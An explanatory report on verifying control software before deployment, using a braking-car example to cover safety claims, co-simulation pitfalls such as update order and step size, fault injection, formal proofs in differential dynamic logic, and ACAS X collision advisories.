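# Assuring the Safety of Control Software Through Modelling and Simulation Before Deployment

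## What a controller's safety claim covers

Control software reads measurements from a physical system and decides what that system should do next. It holds a car in its lane, keeps an aircraft level or sets the dose of an insulin pump. According to *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, a 2020 column by the MIT safety engineer Leveson, engineers rarely gave software direct control of dangerous equipment before about 1980 but now use it to control most systems. Because a bad decision can injure or kill, developers study the software together with a model of the physical system before they release it. They run the two together in simulation, prove theorems about them, search for failures and estimate how often failures will happen. All of this work supports claims of one general form, which determines what the evidence can and cannot show.

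### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, whether it is a car or a patient's metabolism. *Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on feedback control, explains the other terms with a car on a straight road. With nobody at the wheel, the car drifts away from the centre line. The controller, which can be a human driver or a computer, decides how to correct the drift. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the distance from the centre line, and turns it into a signal the controller can read. An actuator turns the controller's decision into a physical effect, here by moving the steering. A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller cannot set, such as a gust of wind or a change in the road surface.

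Driving with closed eyes is open-loop control, because the driver acts without information about the car's position. Closed-loop control uses feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, defines as two systems connected so that each influences the other. A steering correction moves the car, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next correction. Recorded sensor data doesn't respond to these corrections, so a tester who plays it into the controller learns little about how the closed loop will behave. Feedback can also make a stable system unstable or carry sensor noise into the motion of the plant.

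A digital controller reads the sensors, picks a command, and holds that command until the next reading. The time between two readings is the sampling period. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a sampling period of 0.1 s covers 2 m between readings, and the command cannot change during those 2 m.

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) uses the term hybrid system for a model that combines the controller's separate steps with continuous physical motion, which differential equations describe. In its example, one car follows another. The follower's acceleration jumps whenever its controller makes a choice, while its speed and position change gradually. The follower brakes too late and crashes. By the time it brakes, no choice within the car's physical limits could prevent the crash, so the controller's mistake came earlier. Whether a decision is safe therefore depends on every future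 state it leaves possible.

### How correct software causes harm

Leveson argues that nobody can judge the safety of control software apart from the plant it controls, because software only outputs bits and harm requires physical energy. Her example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

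A controller can act only on its internal model of the plant, which may be wrong. If software wrongly computes that an aircraft is stalling, it will issue the correct command for escaping a stall, which may endanger a healthy aircraft. Leveson considers this mismatch between model and plant the most common cause of accidents that begin with an unsafe control action. In the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined over 40 years, she found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This evidence comes from one expert's cases, and her claim is hard to disprove because an investigator can redescribe almost any accident as a missing requirement.

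Older figures from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, give weaker support for the same conclusion. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press summary, attributes 44% of 34 control-system incidents primarily to inadequate specification and 15% to design and implementation. The analysis dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprinted it unchanged and described the findings as still valid. HSE also chose its case studies to show that obvious defects were preventable, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs across industry.

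### The form of a safety claim

Put in words, a safety claim runs as follows: from these starting states, under these disturbances, in this model, the bad state never occurs. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for a theorem prover that handles hybrid systems, write the same thing as a formula:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] req

Here *init* describes the permitted starting states, *ctrl* is one round of decisions by the controller, and *plant* is the physical motion until the next round. The star means that the pair repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and *req* is the safety property, the statement that the bad state does not occur. Because the motion in the model may stop after any length of time up to the sampling period, *req* must hold at every moment. The arrow means that the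 formula is still true if the system starts outside *init*, but it then guarantees nothing about safety.

A claim about "every possible run" covers many concrete controllers, because Quesel and colleagues deliberately let their controllers either accelerate or brake wherever the rules permit both. The modeller represents disturbances in the plant with an inequality rather than an equation, so the car's real acceleration can differ from the commanded value within a stated bound.

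### A car approaching an obstacle

From here on, this report uses a small example from *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021), which follows Platzer. A car drives in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller can only accelerate or brake. The car's speed v is 20 m/s (72 km/h), it accelerates at A = 2 m/s², it brakes at b = 6 m/s², and its controller decides at least once every e = 0.1 s. The bad state is a collision. The controller may always brake, so the question is how large the gap must be before it may accelerate.

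A car braking from speed v at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its bare stopping distance is v²/(2b) metres. For this car at 20 m/s, that is 400/12 = 33.3 m. If the gap is smaller, the car will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does.

A controller that accelerates whenever the gap exceeds 33.3 m will nevertheless crash, because once it has chosen to accelerate it may be stuck with the choice for a full sampling period. The safe rule has to count what happens in that time. In 0.1 s of acceleration the car covers ve + Ae²/2 = 2.01 m and reaches v + Ae = 20.2 m/s. Stopping from 20.2 m/s takes (v + Ae)²/(2b) = 34.0 m. Add the two distances and collect terms, and the controller may accelerate only if the gap is at least

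[v² + (A + b)(Ae² + 2ev)] / (2b) = 36.0 m.

Of the 2.7 m above the bare stopping distance, the car covers 2.0 m before it can brake, and the other 0.7 m comes from the extra speed. If the gap is exactly at the limit, the car may come to rest touching the obstacle. Xiang and colleagues require the gap to be "greater than" the limit instead of "at least" the limit, which leaves some space.

Suppose a controller uses the bare distance, without those 2.7 m, and accelerates with a gap of 33.4 m. One period later the gap is 31.4 m and the speed is 20.2 m/s, and even full braking from that point ends in an impact at 5.6 m/s, about 20 km/h. Quesel and colleagues point out that adding a fixed safety margin would not fix the rule, because the margin needed grows with speed. It is 1.3 m at 10 m/s and 5.3 m at 40 m/s. A longer sampling period also increases the required gap, which rises to 47.0 m at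 20 m/s when the period is 0.5 s.

A theorem prover can prove the rule for all values of the symbols at once, so the mathematics of the example is not in doubt. The rule's omissions are a bigger problem. For instance, it doesn't account for moving obstacles. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car is outside the claim's starting states and will hit the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s, even with the brakes fully on and the software working correctly.

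### Where a claim can fail

Each part of the claim can be wrong on its own, most obviously the plant model. In the example, the car brakes at 6 m/s² from the instant of the command, which no real car does, and a car with weaker brakes than the model's would break the rule. Zheng, Julien and colleagues, in *Perceptions on the State of the Art in Verification and Validation*, describe a case from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless cars. One car's hardware interface limited how fast the steering could move, to protect the steering system. The path planner, the software that chose the car's route, did not account for this limit. When it commanded a sharp turn at higher speed, the car could not follow and nearly collided. More than 300 miles of test driving had not exposed the fault.

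A plant model can also be wrong in a way that makes every controller look safe. Quesel and colleagues model a cruise control that should never exceed a set speed, using equations of motion that apply only up to that speed. Their safety proof succeeds, but it also succeeds for a faulty controller that always accelerates, because the modelled car cannot go any faster than the set speed. Once they let the car pass that speed in the model, the proof still succeeds for the original controller and fails for the faulty one. A modeller can test almost any claim this way, with little effort, by swapping in a deliberately bad controller.

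The claim also rests on assumptions about people and surroundings, which are easy to overlook because the model often has no symbol for them. In the simplest version of the braking example, one variable, v, stands for both the car's speed and the speed its sensor reports, so the claim depends on an unstated assumption that sensors are perfect. Xiang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by splitting each quantity into a physical value and a sensed one. It can fail in practice, since attackers can alter an autonomous car's distance measurements by shining a laser into its sensor. If the sensor reads 2 m too long, a car 35 m from the obstacle would measure 37 m, accelerate for one period, and hit the obstacle at 3.5 m/s. People are harder to model. Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, note that operators now mostly supervise computers, and that software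 design can itself cause errors such as mode confusion, in which the operator misjudges what the automation is doing.

A safety claim may cover the wrong property. The tutorial's opening example proves that a car never travels backward, which has no bearing on collisions. A claim about the obstacle ahead likewise leaves out the risk of being hit from behind after braking hard. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies claims of this form to a car controlled by a neural network, with separate conditions for a vehicle in front and a vehicle behind.

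Specialists disagree about how much formal methods help with this problem. Quesel and colleagues consider it a major benefit that a proof forces designers to find and write down suitable safety properties. Leveson argues that formal verification can only show that two formal models agree, and Leveson and Thomas add that formal notation may make a flawed requirement harder to spot, because experts from other disciplines cannot read it. Both points seem right. Writing the property down exposes gaps to people who can read the notation, but it doesn't help with hazards none of them has thought of.

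Finally, the deployed software may differ from the controller in the model. Braking at the bare stopping distance of 33.3 m is safe in a model whose controller reacts the instant the car reaches that point. Quesel and colleagues analyse such a controller and consider it difficult, if not impossible, to build, because it needs continuous sensing. A team that proved that version safe and then deployed a controller with a 0.1 s sampling period would have deployed the one that crashes at 5.6 m/s. Later changes can also make the software differ from the model. FMLink gives changes after commissioning as the primary cause of 20% of the HSE incidents.

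### Kinds of evidence

A single bad run shows that a system is unsafe, but good runs prove much less because, as Platzer observes, most of these systems have infinitely many states, which no finite set of tests can cover. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

Simulating the controller and plant together shows what happens from one chosen start under one set of disturbances. A mathematical proof covers every start and every disturbance in the claim, for as long as the modelled system runs. Reachability analysis computes the states the system can reach, or a larger set that contains them, so that engineers can check whether a bad state is among them. Falsification is an automated search for a run that violates the property, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that do this without looking inside the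 system. Failure probability estimation gives an estimate of how often runs go wrong when the disturbances follow a stated distribution. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups it with falsification as a sampling method. Engineers also test the final software and hardware, often with the real control computer connected to a simulated plant, to find differences between the controller they analysed and the one they will ship. None of these methods checks the plant model, which engineers can do using measurements of real machines and patients, together with accident investigations.

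## Running the controller and the plant together in simulation

To simulate a closed loop, engineers need a model of the plant and either the controller itself or a model of it. The controller and the plant model seldom come from the same tool. Software engineers write the controller as code or draw it as a block diagram, while mechanical engineers solve the plant's differential equations in specialized packages.

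Companies also have commercial reasons to use co-simulation. *Co-simulation*, a 2018 survey by Gomes, Thule and colleagues, explains that separate teams and outside suppliers design the parts of a large system, each with its own specialised software, and that a supplier may not want to share a model that reveals how its product works. Co-simulation avoids both problems. Each model keeps its own solver, and a coordinating program called the orchestrator moves the models forward in time and passes values between them. The survey found at least 48 reported industrial applications between 2011 and 2016, most of which joined only two simulators.

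Gomes, Thule and colleagues distinguish a model's validity, how well it matches the real system, from a simulator's accuracy, how well it computes what the model implies. *An Empirical Survey on Co-simulation* (2019) applies accuracy to joined models. A co-simulation is accurate if its results match those of the single model that the parts would form if combined. Engineers usually have nothing to compare the results with, because co-simulation doesn't require them to write that combined model.

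### What a packaged model exposes

The common packaging format is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a free standard. Its current version is 3.0.2, which the FMI Project's *FMI 2.0.5 and FMI 3.0.2 released* (2024) describes as a maintenance release with no new features. The project's news page lists no later release of the core standard up to July 2026. In June 2025, it reported 250 supporting tools.

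The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* calls a packaged model a Functional Mock-up Unit, or FMU. An FMU is a ZIP file containing a model description and the model itself, as compiled code, source code or both. The description lists the variables that other models may read or set and the dependencies among them. The orchestrator reads the description's capability flags to find out which optional operations the model supports, such as saving its state. If the supplier ships only compiled code, the equations, the solver and the solver's internal steps stay hidden. A brake manufacturer could therefore ship an FMU that takes a requested braking force and returns the delivered force, without showing how the valves work.

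FMI has three interface types. A co-simulation FMU includes its own solver, while a model-exchange FMU uses the solver of the tool that loads it. Scheduled execution, added in version 3.0 in 2022, lets an outside scheduler trigger individual pieces of control code, which makes it easier to package a controller as a virtual control computer. An add-on from the FMI Project (2025) covers CAN, a network that carries messages between a car's computers, so that a team can simulate the network as well as the models it connects.

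The standard doesn't include the orchestrator. Two teams can load the same FMUs, follow the standard exactly, and get different results.

### The coordinating algorithm

Frasheri, Ejersbo and colleagues (2021), in *RMQFMU*, describe the basic calls in the INTO-CPS tools, an open-source set of co-simulation software whose orchestrator has the name Maestro. For the braking car of the previous section, with a communication step of 0.1 s, the cycle runs as follows:

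1. The orchestrator reads the outputs: the gap and speed from the car model, and the commanded acceleration from the controller.
2. It copies each output to the input that needs it.
3. It tells each model to advance by 0.1 s. The car's solver may take many smaller steps of its own during that time.
4. It moves the simulated clock forward by 0.1 s and starts again.

A model normally gets no new inputs in the middle of a communication step, so its solver has to use assumed values. The simplest method is to hold each input at its last value. Some orchestrators instead extend the recent trend with a line or a curve, which is more accurate for smooth signals but can smear out a jump.

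The orchestrator can advance the models in parallel (the Jacobi method) or in turn (the Gauss-Seidel method). In the Jacobi method, every model uses the values exchanged at the start of the step. In the Gauss-Seidel method, as *fmiSwap* (2023) describes it, the orchestrator sets the first model's inputs, advances it, collects its outputs, and then moves on to the next model, which can use the new values. Gomes, Thule and colleagues consider the Gauss-Seidel method more accurate. It is slower because the models cannot all run at the same time on separate processors.

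For the braking car, this choice decides whether there is a crash. The correct rule allows acceleration at 20 m/s only if the gap is at least 36.0 m. Suppose the gap is exactly 36.0 m when the controller takes its reading. In a parallel update, the controller's new command is ready only at the end of the step, so the car keeps accelerating under the previous command until then. By that time the car is 2.0 m closer to the obstacle than it was at the reading, and the rule had only 2.7 m in reserve. The new command is to accelerate, so the car accelerates for another 0.1 s. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s.

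If the orchestrator advances the controller first and passes its command straight to the car, the same car stops just touching the obstacle, as calculated. The table gives the outcome for four ways of running the same correct rule, with the controller deciding every 0.1 s in every case.

| How the orchestrator runs the models | Communication step | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, controller first | 0.1 s | 0 m/s |
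| In parallel | 0.01 s | 1.8 m/s |
| In parallel | 0.1 s | 5.7 m/s |
| In parallel, with the distance sensor as a third model | 0.1 s | 8.1 m/s |

The last row shows that dividing the system into more packages can by itself change the result. When the models update in parallel, each model that a value passes through adds one communication step of delay, so the car now acts on a reading 0.2 s old.

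The simulation method causes all of these crashes, since the modelled car has no such delay. But real cars do have one, because a controller needs time to read its sensors, compute and send a command. If that takes 0.1 s, the parallel run is the realistic one, and the in-turn run shows a safe stop where the real car would crash. The rule for such a car needs a gap of 38.7 m instead of 36.0 m. The safest course is to include every real delay explicitly in one of the models, then choose an exchange scheme that adds none. FMI 3.0 helps because its event mode lets models exchange values without advancing simulated time.

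Delays also arise when a co-simulation exchanges data with something outside it. Frasheri and colleagues built an FMU that passes messages to and from a real robot or a separate simulator. In one set-up, a monitor stops a simulated farm robot when the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below a threshold. Their experiments showed that the FMU also had to output the newest available data, so they built a further version that does. In tests with recorded data from an industrial robot arm, they let the FMU accept messages up to 300 ms old to bridge gaps in the recording. A delay that long may be harmless for a slow farm robot, but a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m in 300 ms.

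### Circular dependencies and missed events

Sometimes neither model can be computed first because each needs the other's current output. If a controller sets the braking force directly from an accelerometer reading, for example, the force and the acceleration determine each other at the same instant. Gomes, Thule and colleagues call this an algebraic loop and cite work showing that ignoring one can produce prohibitively large errors. To find these loops, the orchestrator needs only information on whether each output depends directly on an input. To solve one, it starts with a guess, computes the result, corrects the guess and repeats until the value converges, though sometimes it doesn't.

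To repeat a step in an FMI co-simulation, the orchestrator saves each model's state before the step, advances the models, compares the results, restores the saved states and runs the step again with better inputs. This is typically the most accurate way to couple models but also the slowest, so some orchestrators stop after a fixed number of corrections. It works only if the FMUs support saving and restoring their states, and it cannot be used with a physical machine because a step on one cannot be undone.

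A simulation can also respond late to events that fall between two exchanges. In the survey's example, a thermostat should switch the heating off at 21 °C and on again at 19 °C, but an orchestrator that compares the temperature with these limits only at exchanges will switch it late. The orchestrator can undo the step and search for the moment of crossing, or predict it from the rate of change. FMI also allows an FMU to stop partway through a step and report an event, which is called early return. In the specification's bouncing-ball example, with a communication step of 0.1 s, a plain run misses the moments when the ball hits the floor, and a run with early return includes them.

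A simulation that misses an event can lead to the wrong verdict. *A flexible architecture for modeling and simulation of diffusional association* (2010) gives a clear example from molecular simulation, in which particles drift until they collide and bind. The program checked for overlapping particles only at the end of each time step, so it missed collisions that began and ended within a step. It missed more collisions when the particles moved faster, and the computed binding rate fell below the reference value. With only this check and a constant step, the researchers would have rejected a valid model configuration. A missed collision in a car simulation could be more dangerous, because it could make an unsafe run appear safe. At 20 m/s with a 0.1 s step, the car moves 2 m between checks, so a check that represents it as a single point can miss any obstacle less than 2 m deep.

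### Errors from changing the step

Smaller communication steps normally reduce errors, and many orchestrators adjust the step size automatically during the simulation. *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations* (2016) tested such a method on a quarter-car model, which represents one wheel and its share of the car's body on a suspension. The adjustment cut the mean error in the power flowing between the models by 70% in about the same computing time.

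The adjustment can also introduce an error of its own, as Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, found. It happens when two models each add up the same flow. Suppose that the car model computes its position from its speed, and a navigation model separately works out the distance travelled from the speed values it receives. The navigation model holds each value constant until the next exchange, so it falls behind while the car speeds up and gains while the car slows down. The difference between the two distances is approximately

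Δx = −½ Σ (q[i+1] − q[i]) Δt[i],

where q[i] is the speed at exchange i and Δt[i] is the length of the step that follows. If the step never changes, the sum reduces to ½ (q[0] − q[n]) Δt, where n is the last exchange. That is zero for a trip that begins and ends at rest, because the losses and gains cancel.

If the car accelerates from rest to 20 m/s with simulation steps of 0.1 s, and the orchestrator switches to 0.01 s when braking begins, the navigation model's position falls 1.0 m behind during acceleration and recovers only 0.1 m during braking. The remaining 0.9 m error is a third of the braking rule's reserve. It would have been zero if the orchestrator had kept the 0.1 s step throughout.

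Kyllingstad's example is a mass on a damped spring. When the step shrank to about a tenth early in the run, the two models were left with permanently different positions for the mass. His formula puts the difference at about 0.01, or 1% of the initial displacement (the paper prints 0.1, which doesn't follow from its own figures). With a different starting velocity, the variable step did better than the fixed one, so varying the step does not always make the error worse. Most of the problem disappears if the models exchange acceleration as well as speed.

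### What researchers have proved about orchestrators

In their survey, Gomes, Thule and colleagues report that a co-simulation converges to the right answer as the communication step shrinks if each model converges on its own and the coupled equations have a certain standard form. This holds whether the models update in parallel, update in turn or repeat steps. Complicated couplings and algebraic loops can make the standard form impossible, and the survey leaves open whether co-simulation converges in general.

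A co-simulation is unstable if small errors grow from step to step until they dominate the result. Gomes, Jungers and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally Constrained Stable Switched Systems and Application to Co-simulation*, study orchestrators that change the step size, the input approximation or the order of exchange during a run. Switching between settings that are each stable can make the co-simulation unstable. As a toy example, suppose the error has two components (x, y), and one setting turns it into (2y, 0) while another turns it into (0, 2x). Using either setting twice in a row eliminates the error, but alternating them turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and so on without limit.

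The algorithm by Gomes, Jungers and colleagues begins with a graph of all the switches that the orchestrator may make. It looks for a cycle of switches that makes errors grow, and removes the link from that cycle whose removal restricts the orchestrator least. It repeats this until no such cycle remains. They prove that the procedure always finishes and that every sequence of switches it leaves is stable. They use it to certify the stability of an orchestrator that picks its settings during the run to suit changing demands for speed and accuracy. The proof assumes a test that can detect instability. No algorithm can do that in every case, but existing methods handled the systems they tried.

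Proving that an orchestrator is stable and convergent doesn't tell an engineer how large the error is at the step size in use. The tutorial *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* (2018) also finds accuracy harder to judge than stability, because so many parameters interact. A rough but easy check is to rerun the same scenario with half the communication step and see whether the verdict or the numbers change. In the parallel run of the braking car, halving the step from 0.1 s to 0.05 s lowers the impact speed from 5.7 to 4.0 m/s, so the simulated crash is at least partly an artifact of the step size.

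### Simulated scenarios in a safety argument

Co-simulation can find real faults. Gomes, Thule and colleagues describe a project to develop the controller for a system that cleans and recirculates a ship engine's exhaust gas. Other departments and outside suppliers had built parts of the plant. The developers joined these groups' models to the controller software through FMI and the INTO-CPS tools, and reproduced and corrected a fault that had previously appeared only in an expensive test with a physical engine. Because they already knew about the fault, this is weaker evidence than finding an unknown one, but it does show that the joined models were good enough to reproduce it.

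Regulators need more than a list of successful runs, and they often ask for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Tola and Larsen, in *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (Fitzgerald, Oda and Macedo, 2021), worked out how co-simulation results could serve as evidence in a safety case. Their example is a self-driving combine harvester. Animals hide in the crop, but it would be unethical to test the machine on live animals, and testers can't produce dense fog on demand.

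They started with hazards and set aside fire, because protection against it is mechanical and hard to co-simulate. For collisions they drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the events that could cause it. Using the tree, they identified heavy rain and dense fog as possible causes, since both shorten the range of cameras and laser sensors. They turned the causes into safety goals in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language that links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it. Separate goals covered rain, fog and inaccurate sensor measurements.

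The co-simulation joined models of the vehicle, its path-following controller, the sensors, the surroundings and a separate safety controller that stops the vehicle if a detected obstacle lies within its braking distance. The 12 runs covered every combination of two obstacle maps, three speeds (1, 2 and 3 m/s) and two sensor settings. The simulation represented fog and rain by limiting the sensors' range to 2 m, and inaccurate measurements by raising their minimum detection distance from the normal 0.5 m to 1 m.

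The harvester stopped in time in the fog and rain runs, and Tola and Larsen entered these as evidence for the two weather goals. It drove over obstacles in some of the runs with inaccurate sensors, so they left that goal without evidence and concluded that the safety mechanisms needed improvement. They also drew the claim that the model matches the real machine as a separate goal, and greyed it out because nobody had yet validated the model. This is the most useful feature of their approach, because it shows readers an unsupported assumption that would normally appear in a footnote.

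The evidence for fog and rain is weaker than the diagram suggests, because both have the same effect in the sensor model and one set of runs supports both goals. The harvester must brake at 2.25 m/s² or more to stop from 3 m/s within 2 m. Any simulation evidence that a heavy machine can do this in a wet field depends on a simple vehicle model that treats the two wheels on each axle as one. The paper offers its method only for a preliminary safety case and recommends simulating more parameter values for greater confidence.

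### Injecting faults

Scenarios like fog test a system whose parts all work. To see what happens when a part breaks, engineers deliberately add faults to the simulation. *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) notes that two major safety standards recommend the practice, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

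*Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025), a study of electric bicycles, describes how to simulate faults in Simulink, a widely used block-diagram tool for control design. The engineer selects a signal or component, picks a faulty behaviour from a library or defines a new one, and chooses when it begins, for instance after a set simulated time. The results feed into a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the consequences of each failure.

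In the braking car example, an engineer might freeze the distance sensor at 40 m. The correct rule then allows acceleration at any speed up to about 21 m/s. A controller that accelerates whenever the rule allows will keep the car near that speed, braking briefly each time the car exceeds it, until the car hits the obstacle at roughly 21 m/s. One run with the frozen sensor makes obvious a failure that runs with a working sensor would not reveal.

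Fault injection can test the effect of a frozen sensor only if an engineer has thought to include that fault. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) notes that even many runs with randomly generated parameters can't guarantee that the simulation includes every relevant fault. It therefore uses fault injection to supplement fault trees and failure analysis, by checking a fault tree that analysts have already drawn. *Towards Formal Fault Injection* describes a related problem with timing. Teams tend to use mathematical methods early in design and fault injection late, and seldom carry what they learn from one to the other. It proposes combining them, so that the design-stage analysis guides the choice of faults and the injection results improve the design.

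### What a finite set of runs can show

A simulated crash is evidence of a fault in the controller only if it still happens when the simulation is rerun with a smaller communication step and a different update order. The engineer can then replay the run to see why the controller failed.

How strongly a dozen successful runs suggest that the software is safe depends on what share of possible starting conditions would expose a fault. Suppose a programming error makes the distance in the car's braking rule 0.1 m too short. The car crashes only if the controller takes a reading inside that 0.1 m band. At 20 m/s the readings are 2 m apart, so about one starting distance in 20 exposes the fault. Twelve runs from randomly chosen distances would all pass 54% of the time. This fault causes impacts of at most 1.1 m/s, but a fault triggered by a rare combination of speed, weather and sensor error could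 be just as hard to find and far more serious.

Running more simulations helps, and engineers can automate the search for scenarios in which the system behaves unsafely. But computing time limits the number of runs. One industrial partner in the INTO-CPS project had co-simulations that took at least two weeks each, which allows at most about 26 runs a year on one machine. Even a million runs would leave some starting points untested.

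## Proving that a model is safe

Unlike a set of simulations, a mathematical proof can cover every starting point at once if the controller's code and the plant's motion both have an exact mathematical meaning. Platzer's differential dynamic logic gives them one, and it has rules for proving formulas such as init → [(ctrl; plant)*] req, the general safety claim stated earlier.

### A language for decisions and motion

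Formulas in the logic describe hybrid programs, which are short programs that mix ordinary programming steps with differential equations. The table lists the pieces that *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses to build these programs. The last column gives the usual way to prove that a property P holds after each piece runs.

| Piece | Meaning | How to prove P afterwards |
|---|---|---|
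| `x := 5` | Set x to a value | Prove P with 5 in place of x |
| `x := *` | Set x to any real number | Prove P for every x |
| `?Q` | Continue only if Q is true | Prove P, taking Q as given |
| `α; β` | Run α, then β | Prove that after α, every run of β ends in P |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β | Prove P after each of them |
| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times | Find an invariant that implies P |
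| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Follow the equation for any length of time while Q is true | Solve the equation, or find an invariant |

As before, [α] P means that P holds after every run of α, but a run that fails a test doesn't count as a violation. If every run fails some test, [α] P is therefore true whatever P is. Modellers avoid this problem by giving the controller at least one option that has no test.

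Most of the rules break a question about a program into questions about its parts, and a computer can apply them mechanically. Loops and differential equations are harder, because a person or a search procedure has to find a suitable invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves.

### Proving the braking rule

The car approaching an obstacle fits on two lines:

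ctrl: `(a := −b) ∪ (?(gap ≥ limit); a := A)`

plant: `t := 0; {gap′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ e}`

The limit, worked out earlier, is 36.0 m at 20 m/s. The clock t stops the motion after at most e = 0.1 s, so that the controller decides again.

The safety property is that the gap never falls below zero, but this property is not an invariant. A car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it now and will violate it a moment later whatever the controller does. An invariant has to exclude hopeless states like that one, and this condition does:

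v² ≤ 2b × gap

Dividing by 2b gives the same condition in metres, which is that the gap must be at least the bare stopping distance, v²/(2b). The car's spare distance is gap − v²/(2b), and the invariant holds exactly when this is zero or more.

If the invariant holds, the car has not crashed, because v² cannot be negative and therefore the gap cannot be either. The claim's starting states include only those in which the invariant already holds. It remains to show that one round of ctrl and plant preserves it. Choosing an acceleration changes neither the gap nor the speed, so only the motion matters. While the car moves, its spare distance changes at the rate

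−v − v × a/b

The first term is the gap closing, and the second is the stopping distance changing with speed.

During braking, a is −b, so the rate is −v + v = 0. Each metre the car travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the spare distance stays the same.

During acceleration, a is A, and the spare distance shrinks by (1 + A/b) metres for every metre travelled. In one sampling period the car covers at most ve + Ae²/2 metres, so the spare distance shrinks by at most (1 + A/b)(ve + Ae²/2), which is 2.7 m at 20 m/s. The limit in the controller's test is the stopping distance plus this amount. A car that passes the test therefore still has a spare distance of zero or more when the period ends. Both choices preserve the invariant, so any number of rounds also preserves it, and the modelled car never hits the obstacle.

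This argument uses only the rate at which one quantity changes, not the solution of the differential equations. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) states the method as the differential invariant rule. The rule helps most with plants whose equations have no simple solution. Air drag, for instance, adds a term −kv² to the car's acceleration. Under braking, the spare distance then grows at the rate kv³/b, so the same invariant still holds. The calculation also shows where a wrong assumption breaks the proof. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but b is set to 6, the spare distance shrinks by 1 m for every 6 m of braking, and the proof fails at the step that requires this distance not to shrink.

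### What the prover does and what people do

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The user enters a formula and builds the proof out of tactics, which are programs that apply many proof rules at once. A core program called the kernel checks every step, so a faulty tactic can make a proof attempt fail but cannot produce a false theorem. When only arithmetic is left, KeYmaera X passes it to an outside tool such as Mathematica or Z3, so the proof also depends on that tool being correct.

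No algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems, so people have to help with hard proofs. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, found that the arithmetic is often the bottleneck. An algorithm for it exists, but in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, and realistic models can have tens or hundreds of variables. They built tools that let a team pass a stuck piece of arithmetic to a specialist and then put the answer back into the main proof. An aircraft system needs this kind of help, although the braking rule does not.

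### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as a redesign of TCAS, the older system that large passenger aircraft had to carry. For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team on run 13, a prototype of the version for crewed aircraft.

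ACAS X aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. This zone is usually pictured as a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft, which the other aircraft, the intruder, must not enter. ACAS X advises pilots only on vertical manoeuvres. Run 13 had 16 advisories for encounters with one intruder, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

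The designers of ACAS X described an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory. In this kind of model, each action leads to various next states with stated probabilities, which here cover whether each aircraft climbs, descends or turns. The designers attached a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, since needless alerts distract pilots. An optimisation program then computed a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of positions and speeds. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the nearest grid points and picks the advisory with the best result, adjusting some scores as it does so, for example when the ground is close.

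This design of ACAS X makes the usual software tests nearly useless, because a tester can execute every line of the lookup code without checking the numbers that determine the decisions. The design also deliberately allows a little risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

### Regions where an advisory is provably safe

ACAS X cannot prevent every near mid-air collision. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no manoeuvre will separate them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked from which positions and speeds each advisory is sure to work. They called these the advisory's safe region.

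Take "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". The least a pilot can do to comply is accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity (g/4) until the climb rate reaches 1,500 ft/min and then hold it. If v is the initial climb rate, u the target rate and a the acceleration, the aircraft's height gain on this path after t seconds is

½at² + vt, until the climb rate reaches u, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that.

Every other way of complying keeps the aircraft at or above this path, so an intruder is safe if it stays more than 100 ft below the path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally. For "do not climb", the intruder must instead stay more than 100 ft above the highest path that the advisory allows.

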